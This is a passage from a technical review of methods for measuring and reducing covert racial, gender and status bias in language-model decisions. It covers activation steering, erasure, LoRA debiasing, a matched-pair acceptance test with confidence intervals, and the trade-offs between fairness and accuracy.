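DSO reduced the gap in all five models. The fixed vector, based on the difference between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped examples, widened it in three. Equal treatment requires a balance between the two choices, and the same vector can overshoot that balance for some occupations and fall short of it for others.

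The Gemma-3 12B result shows why the researchers averaged the size of the gap over occupations. Before DSO, the model's stereotyped choices in some occupations almost cancelled out its counter-stereotyped choices in others, so its overall lean towards stereotypes was only 0.8 points. DSO nearly halved the average size of the gap, but the overall lean rose to 13.5 points.

Accuracy fell moderately in most models. When the two people had different occupations, four of the models became at most 3.6 points less accurate at picking the right person, while Llama lost 9 points. On a second set of images, DSO again reduced the hiring gap in Qwen 2.5 7B, from 33.1 to 15.3 points, but less in Gemma-3 4B, from 38.6 to 29.8.

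The text-only test had language models work out which person a pronoun referred to. In Qwen 2.5 3B, DSO reduced the gap from 60.4 points to 5.9. But when the sentence made the answer clear, the model wrongly answered "don't know" in 45.6% of cases, up from 13.6%. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the gap fell from 53.5 points to 6.6, and the rate of wrong "don't know" answers rose only from 10.9% to 17.9%. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test text résumés.

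DSO also resembles training. The researchers applied it after the model's normalisation layers, which already rescale each number, so an engineer could write the learned a and b into the model permanently as new weights and get the same result. DSO effectively trains a very small part of the model on its decisions and adds a control for the strength. Its success is therefore evidence for using equal decisions as the training target, but weaker evidence on whether to edit activations or weights. The researchers did not compare DSO with ordinary fine-tuning.

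### Making a model represent race more strongly

Sun and colleagues found that alignment made word pairings more biased and made Llama 3 treat "black" and "white" as colours. They then used steering to test whether restoring the racial meaning, the opposite of erasing it, would reduce the bias. They ran the aligned 8B model on the phrase "Race: black and white", saved the activations at the two colour words, and used them to replace the activations at the same words in the pairing prompts, instead of adding a vector.

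The share of responses that paired "black" with the negative words fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, where 50% would mean no preference. The researchers replaced ten consecutive layers at a time, and the early layers worked best. With layers 5 to 14, the pairing of "black" with unpleasant words fell from 100% to 75%, with guilt from 100% to 82.5%, and with weapons from 90% to 70%. Replacements that started after layer 18 had little effect. Each of these figures comes from only 40 prompts, so a fall from 100% to 75% means ten answers changed.

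Replacing activations might also reduce bias by disrupting the model. The weak effect in later layers is evidence against this, but early edits can disrupt more layers. Injecting activations for the same words, taken from a prompt about colours, would be a better control.

Sun and colleagues also trained the model with LoRA on 431 examples in which the questions used "black" and "white" ambiguously and the answers treated them as races. This lowered the share of biased pairings from 97.3% to 42.4%, and training only the first 20 layers worked just as well. The paper's introduction attributes this 54.9-point reduction to injecting activations, but it came from the LoRA training.

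The training reduced overt bias too:

| Layers trained | Biased answers to explicit prompts | Biased answers on BBQ | No clear answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.1% | 46.5% | 0.7% |
| Early | 11.5% | 26.4% | 3.7% |
| Late | 15.1% | 40.7% | 17.4% |
| All | 0.5% | 31.1% | 16.8% |

Training the early layers gave the best balance, because the other two versions often failed to give a clear answer. The LoRA training had a larger effect than the injection, but it is weaker evidence for the role of race awareness, because the model may have learned to discuss unfairness as well as to read the words as races. In one sample answer, the model wrote that Black and white employees often experience workplace policies differently "due to disparities in enforcement and corporate bias".

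### Whether to strengthen or erase

Sun and colleagues reduced bias by strengthening the representation of race, while Karvonen and Marks closed most of the hiring gaps they measured by removing it. Both results could be right if bias arises in two different ways.

Sun and colleagues propose that post-training gives a model a safeguard against racial bias, but that the safeguard works only when the model represents race. A weak or ambiguous cue would leave it inactive. The other explanation is that the representation of race directly influences the decision, for example by raising or lowering the score for "accept".

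A single formula covers both remedies:

h′ = h + (s − 1) × (h · u − b) u

Here b is the midpoint between the groups along u. Setting s to 0 erases the difference between the group averages, 1 leaves the activations alone, and 2 doubles the difference. Groups that average 3 and 1 would both move to 2 at s = 0, and to 4 and 0 at s = 2. The two explanations predict different results:

| Test | If a safeguard must notice race | If race feeds the decision |
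|---|---|---|
| Erase the signal | Gap stays or grows | Gap shrinks |
| Strengthen the signal | Gap shrinks | Gap grows |
| Name the group instead of using an indirect cue | Less bias | As much bias or more |
| Use a base model with no safeguard | Strengthening doesn't help | Erasing still helps |

Erasure tests support the direct explanation, at least in hiring. In Karvonen and Marks's experiment, removing the signal shrank most of the gaps produced by names and colleges in four post-trained models. If a safeguard had been keeping those gaps small, removing the signal should have widened them.

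The evidence on strengthening is mixed. Sun and colleagues' word pairings support the safeguard explanation. But strengthening the signal for Black identity led to more predictions of belligerence in Ahsan and Wallace's hospital notes. It also led to mortgage denials in Gemma in Tripathy and Buckmann's study, though they found the opposite asymmetry in Qwen. Both studies used artificially strong steering.

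Results on naming the group are also mixed. Hofmann and colleagues, testing GPT-3.5, and *ImplicitBBQ* both found more bias when the group was indicated indirectly than when it was named, as the safeguard explanation predicts. But Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialects made DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o mini more biased in side-by-side ratings. The prediction about base models remains open, because Sun and colleagues ran their intervention only on an aligned model, and Karvonen and Marks used only post-trained ones.

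For résumés with names, erasure is better supported than strengthening. Sun and colleagues' tests show that the aligned model already represented names as racial, so there was little left to strengthen. Strengthening is more likely to work for dialect, which a model might treat as informal spelling without connecting it to a group.

Even then, detecting the group doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Wang and colleagues found that post-training shifted the effect of race and gender in candidates' favour and the effect of disability against them. If the same pattern holds for indirect cues, strengthening the group signal could increase both an advantage for Black candidates and the penalty for disabled candidates.

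Erasure might also improve security. Tripathy and Buckmann made Gemma consistently biased by training fewer than 6,000 parameters in a single layer, so a model that treats groups equally can be easy to corrupt. Removing the signal might make this harder, though someone able to retrain the model could probably also disable the erasure.

The most direct test would be to vary s from 0 to 2 in a base model and its post-trained version, using the same matched applications, first with names and then with dialect. If race is an input to the decision, the gap should grow steadily with s in both versions. If a safeguard has to detect race before it can act, the gap in the post-trained version should start to shrink once the signal is strong enough.

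## Checking whether an intervention worked

After erasing a demographic signal, steering a model's activations or retraining its weights, an engineer still has to show that the model's decisions changed. The same test can work for all three methods because it requires only the model's decisions before and after the intervention.

### An acceptance test

The engineer should set a pass mark before running the test, such as a remaining gap of less than 1 percentage point in either direction. The test has seven parts:

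1. Build new matched pairs from files and names that played no part in fitting the edit, training the model or choosing the strength of the intervention.
2. Include at least one new cue and one new context. A remedy fitted on names should also face colleges or dialect, and one fitted on single decisions should also face a ranking or another company's description.
3. Run the original and altered models on the same pairs, using the prompt that the employer or lender will use. Count the pairs in which only group A gets a favourable decision and those in which only group B does.
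4. Report refusals for each group, and count each refusal as whatever would happen to the applicant.
5. Report the overall acceptance rate, since a model that rejects everyone has no gap.
6. Check the model's decisions on files with known right answers.
7. Repeat the test after any later fine-tuning, model update or change of prompt.

Karvonen and Marks covered much of this list when they tested their edit, but most of their prompts lacked detailed job descriptions, and their résumés had no known correct decisions to compare the model's decisions with.

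Hiring decisions seldom have a clear right answer, but an engineer can construct test cases that do. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether elite Chilean surnames affect decisions on hiring, university selection, research fellowships and legal aid. Each of its 192 synthetic profiles had four kinds of relevant evidence and a correct score calculated by a fixed rule. Claude Sonnet 5 ranked the profiles almost exactly as the rule did, with a rank correlation of 0.988. Llama 4 Maverick's correlation was 0.722, and it missed the correct score by 58 points on average. A small difference in how a model treats the names is more reassuring if the model can also tell strong applicants from weak ones.

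The last part of the test matters because later training can undo a remedy. *GRADIEND* (2025) applied a debiasing method to several models and then fine-tuned them on a pronoun task. DistilBERT kept the improvement but GPT-2 lost it. These results come from stereotype tests, not from decisions. Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (*RobustDebias*, 2026) warn that fine-tuning BERT models on task data can also amplify biases in that data. Fine-tuning also changes a model's activations, so the stored direction used for erasure or steering may no longer fit them.

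### Confidence intervals for paired decisions

Suppose an engineer runs 1,000 matched pairs before and after an intervention, with these results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable decision for group A only | 70 | 25 |
| Favourable decision for group B only | 40 | 20 |
| Same decision for both | 890 | 955 |
| Decision gap (points) | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 95% confidence interval (points) | 0.9 to 5.1 | −0.8 to 1.8 |

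The gap before the intervention is (70 − 40) / 1,000, or 3.0 points. The interval depends mainly on how many pairs received different decisions. PSIAIMS's *Confidence intervals for Paired Proportions in SAS*, a guide for users of statistical software, notes that the simplest formula gives unreliable intervals. It describes a correction by Bonett and Price, which adds 1 to each of the two counts and 2 to the number of pairs N:

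p_A = (n_A + 1) / (N + 2) and p_B = (n_B + 1) / (N + 2)

interval = (p_A − p_B) ± 1.96 × √[ (p_A + p_B − (p_A − p_B)²) / (N + 2) ]

Before the intervention, p_A is 71/1,002, or 0.0709, and p_B is 41/1,002, or 0.0409. Their difference is 0.0299 and the square root is 0.0105, so the interval runs from 0.9 to 5.1 points. After the intervention, the counts are 25 and 20, and the same calculation gives an interval from −0.8 to 1.8 points.

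The second interval includes zero, so the engineer has no clear evidence of a remaining gap. But it also includes 1.8 points, so the result does not establish that the gap is under 1 point. That requires an equivalence test, which tests whether the data rule out gaps of 1 point or more in either direction. The usual version, at the 5% level, checks whether a 90% interval lies entirely between −1 and 1 points. Here the 90% interval is −0.6 to 1.6, so the model fails. If the gap and the share of differing decisions stayed the same, the engineer would need about 4,900 pairs for the model to pass, and more to be reasonably sure of passing.

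Abdullah X set such a margin in advance, at 0.10 standard deviations of the score. Five of the eight models passed. GPT-5.4 Mini and GPT-5.4 Nano showed no detectable advantage for elite surnames, but their intervals were too wide to rule one out. Llama 4 Maverick showed a small but detectable advantage of 0.095 standard deviations, and also failed because its interval extended past the margin. An ordinary significance test would have grouped the two GPT models with the five that passed.

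The size of the improvement is uncertain too. In the worked example the gap fell by 2.5 points, but if the two runs were independent samples, the interval for that fall would be roughly 0 to 5 points. An engineer who runs the same pairs both times can get a narrower interval by scoring each pair +1, 0 or −1 before and after, and calculating the interval from the changes in each pair's score.

The engineer should also report that the number of differing decisions fell from 110 to 45, because differences in opposite directions cancel out in the gap. Some of the 45 may be random. The engineer can check this by submitting identical files twice.

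Reusing a résumé makes an audit look more precise than it is. Karvonen and Marks averaged gaps over four instructions and calculated the error bars as if the four runs were independent, although all used the same 111 résumés. If the errors were correlated, the true intervals are wider. Each instruction also had only 222 pairs for race. If 4.5% of those pairs received different decisions, as in the example, the interval would extend about 2.8 points on either side of the gap. The results are strong evidence that the edit removed most of a 10-point gap, but don't show that less than 1 point remains under any one instruction.

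McNemar's significance test divides the difference between the two counts by the square root of their sum. The result is 30/√110, or 2.86, before the intervention (p = 0.004) and 5/√45, or 0.75, after it (p = 0.46). In small audits, the choice of test version can change whether a result is significant. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, give a medical example with 161 pairs, of which 16 changed in one direction and 6 in the other. The standard version gives p = 0.033 and the exact version 0.053. They advise against the exact version because it misses too many real differences, which in a bias audit would make a biased model more likely to pass. They recommend a "mid-p" version, which gives 0.035 here and had a false-positive rate no higher than the intended 5% in all 9,595 simulated scenarios.

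### Why a probe at chance is not enough

After erasing a signal, researchers often train a new probe to predict a person's group, but the probe's failure doesn't prove that the intervention reduced bias. The probe may be underpowered, as Hai and Li showed, or may miss a nonlinear signal, and later layers may recover the group from unedited tokens. The edit may even have increased the bias, as race averaging did in LLaMA's hiring decisions.

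An intervention can work even if a probe still predicts gender better than chance. Suppose an edit makes every hiring decision independent of the applicant's name. If more women than men in the applicant pool have nursing experience, a probe can still predict gender from that experience, which the model needs to assess. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues make the same point about medical models in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026). Those models' activations can reveal a patient's group simply because symptoms differ between groups.

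### Do measures of representations predict decisions?

*Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues, 2020) was the first large test of this link, and it used word vectors. The researchers measured bias in the vectors with the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which compares, for example, how close male and female words are to words about careers and family. They made the vectors more or less biased, then used them to build systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. Across hundreds of models in English and Spanish, the correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the systems' output was moderately high in a few conditions and absent or negative in most.

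Later studies traced part of the mismatch to how researchers measured bias. An internal measure had correlated strongly with bias in an application when both used the same dataset. When *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) computed the internal measure on a different dataset, the measure explained only 2.5% of the variation in the application's bias. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' comparison using the same words for both measures. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns but stayed weak or absent for hate speech. A pronoun system built on vectors with a WEAT score of zero was still biased.

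Other evidence suggests a stronger link between bias in a pre-trained model and bias after it is fine-tuned or prompted. *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) cites a 2021 study in which reducing bias before fine-tuning also reduced it in the fine-tuned models. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) used the same metric for the pre-trained model and the prompted task, and found that bias can carry over from the model to the task.

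A correlation across models doesn't show what happens when an engineer changes one of them. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tested such a change in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained three models to give "women" and "men" equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. They then fine-tuned the models on three datasets of people's records to predict income, employment or credit risk. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The last three rows give the difference between women's and men's rates of positive predictions, in percentage points.

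| Measure | Without the training | With the training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability gap between "women" and "men" | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| Employment | 5.1 | 4.5 |
| Income | 30.8 | 30.3 |
| Credit risk | 5.0 | 11.8 |

The training removed almost 90% of the bias in the answers but had little effect on two of the three prediction tasks and more than doubled the gap on the third. Across all three models and three fairness measures, 23 of 27 comparisons improved, mostly by small amounts. Some improvement therefore survived fine-tuning, but the first row of the table does not reliably show how much.

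The first measure, which Arzaghi and colleagues call "intrinsic", comes from the model's answers about named groups. Their method trains those answers, so it is closer to output-level training than to erasure. The records state each person's sex, so the study provides little evidence about covert bias. It does support the earlier evidence that the training target matters. When the researchers used DPO to make Llama prefer the less stereotyped answer, the probability gap fell only from 0.56 to 0.51.

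Abdullah X also compared associations with decisions, in newer models. Asked to divide 100 probability points among levels of prestige, Gemini 3.6 Flash gave elite surnames 62 more high-status points than common ones, but its decisions on otherwise identical profiles were practically the same for both. For Llama 4 Maverick, the gap was only 7 points, but the standardised effect on decisions was the largest of any model. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision effect was 0.20. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, and a correlation is hard to detect when nearly all the decision effects are close to zero. The associations also came from the models' answers, not their activations.

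Evidence from the activations of current models is scarcer. In an exploratory analysis, Karvonen and Marks looked for sparse autoencoder features that affected hiring decisions on simple prompts. Models in which more of these features related to race or gender tended to show larger gaps on realistic prompts. But the sample was small, the researchers could have run the analysis in many ways, and they had inconsistent results when they tried to predict which anti-bias instructions would fail. For now, researchers can use such a measure to decide where to look for bias, but they need matched decisions to tell whether a remedy worked.

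### When removing group information creates errors

If a model's activations have exactly the same distribution in two groups, any decision based only on them must select both groups at the same rate. That causes errors when the groups differ in the outcome that the model is supposed to predict. Suppose 50% of the applicants in group A would repay a loan and 30% of those in group B would. A perfect model would approve 50% and 30%. If the lender has to approve the same share of both, some decisions will be wrong:

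| Approval rate in both groups | Minimum error rate, group A | Minimum error rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 0% |
| 40% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 0% | 20% |

At an approval rate of 40%, for example, at least 10% of group A are good borrowers whom the lender rejects, and at least 10% of group B are approved but will not repay. Parikh and colleagues give the general rule:

e_A + e_B ≥ |π_A − π_B|

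Here e is a group's error rate and π is the share of the group with the positive outcome. If π is 0.5 for one group and 0.3 for the other, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.2. The rule limits only their sum, so the errors can all fall on one group.

Equal treatment of matched pairs is a different requirement from equal approval rates. A lender that looks only at income and credit history makes the same decision on two files that differ only in the name, so its decision gap is zero. It may still approve 50% of one group and 30% of the other, because the groups' incomes and credit histories differ. A lender could also equalise approval rates by giving one group a bonus, but it would then treat matched files differently. Covert bias concerns matched files, so the acceptance test uses matched pairs, and the bound doesn't stop a model from passing that test.

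Erasure can also remove information about qualifications if the edit is fitted on unmatched files or removes every trace of the group.

Parikh and colleagues measured the trade-off on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, after artificially widening the difference in outcomes between the groups. The table shows results for a dataset called Dutch. The last column comes from a milder method, which makes the groups' representations alike only among people with the same outcome.

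| | No erasure | Group erased | Erased within each outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best probe's AUC for the group | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Gap in selection rates (points) | 30 | 1 | 27 |
| Gap in error rates (points) | 5 | 31 | 3 |
| AUC for the task | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

Full erasure reduced the probe's accuracy almost to chance and nearly equalised selection rates between groups, but it made the model much less accurate and its errors much less equal. The milder method avoided both problems, though it needs training data with known outcomes.

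Full erasure increased the gap in error rates on four of the five tabular datasets but reduced it on the fifth and on both X-ray tasks, where accuracy hardly fell. On the X-ray tasks, however, it widened the difference between the sexes in how reliable a positive prediction was. None of the methods removed all information about the group, so these results describe partial erasure.

The bound also assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. If group B's figure is 30% because loan officers wrongly marked good borrowers as bad, some of the "errors" caused by equal approval rates would be correct decisions. A lender therefore needs to know how its outcome data was produced before using the bound to argue against equal approval rates.

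### Clinical decisions

In medicine, a patient's demographic group is sometimes relevant. Breast cancer is much rarer in men than in women, so a model that gave both sexes the same risk would be wrong. Ahsan and Wallace chose not to aim for equal positive rates because forcing the rates to match could make a model ignore clinical features associated with race.

Race should not affect the answer in the chosen tasks. In the pain test, every patient needed medication. Uterine fibroids are a harder case because they are more common among Black patients. But the model's task was to look for evidence of risk in one patient's history, and a higher rate in the population is not evidence in that history. The higher rate could be appropriate to use in a different task, such as estimating how many patients in a region will need treatment.

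Matched pairs are also harder to build in medicine. Changing "male" to "female" in a chart leaves the rest of the file unchanged, but a real patient of the other sex might have different anatomy, other illnesses or different symptoms of the same disease. Even the milder form of erasure can mislead, because making all sick patients look alike to the model hides the difference if one group's patients tend to have more severe disease.

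A hospital therefore needs clinicians to sort the test cases by whether a patient's group should affect the decision, before anyone sees the model's answers. The hospital then measures the decision gap between groups in cases where group should not matter, and accuracy within each group in cases where it should. If a remedy closes the gap but lowers accuracy in the cases where group matters, it has removed information that the doctors need.

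### Access and upkeep

Anyone who can submit files to a model can run the acceptance test, but applying a remedy requires more access. Erasure and steering involve reading and changing the model's activations, which usually requires open weights or the developer's cooperation. A lender that uses a closed model can retrain it only if the provider offers fine-tuning.

An activation edit also has to run every time the model does. This adds little computation. In Gemma-3 12B, the edit that Karvonen and Marks used adds fewer than a million multiplications per token to the roughly 12 billion the model already performs. Maintenance is the larger burden, because a software update that drops the edit would bring back the old decisions without any error message. Running a small set of matched pairs after each update would catch this. An engineer can also avoid the problem by using an edit that fits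 into the weights, such as Direct Steering Optimization.

Training changes the weights once, and the new model then runs in ordinary software. However, the developer needs examples of covert bias, and general safety data contains few. The model learns little from pairs that already receive the same decision. In the worked example, 11% of pairs received different decisions, so the developer would have to test about 9,000 pairs to find 1,000 that did. A less biased model would require more. By contrast, Karvonen and Marks found their directions with 116 short scenarios, and didn't need the model to make a biased decision on any of them.

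Both approaches require more work when the model is updated. Directions from the old model won't fit the new one's activations, but an engineer can recompute them by running the same scenarios through the new model. A developer can reuse the matched files for training, but has to repeat the training itself, and also has to generate new targets if the old ones came from the old model's decisions.

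Users who can't edit or retrain a model can still delete names, or score each file under a name from each group and average the two scores, which doubles the number of requests. Either workaround needs the same acceptance test.
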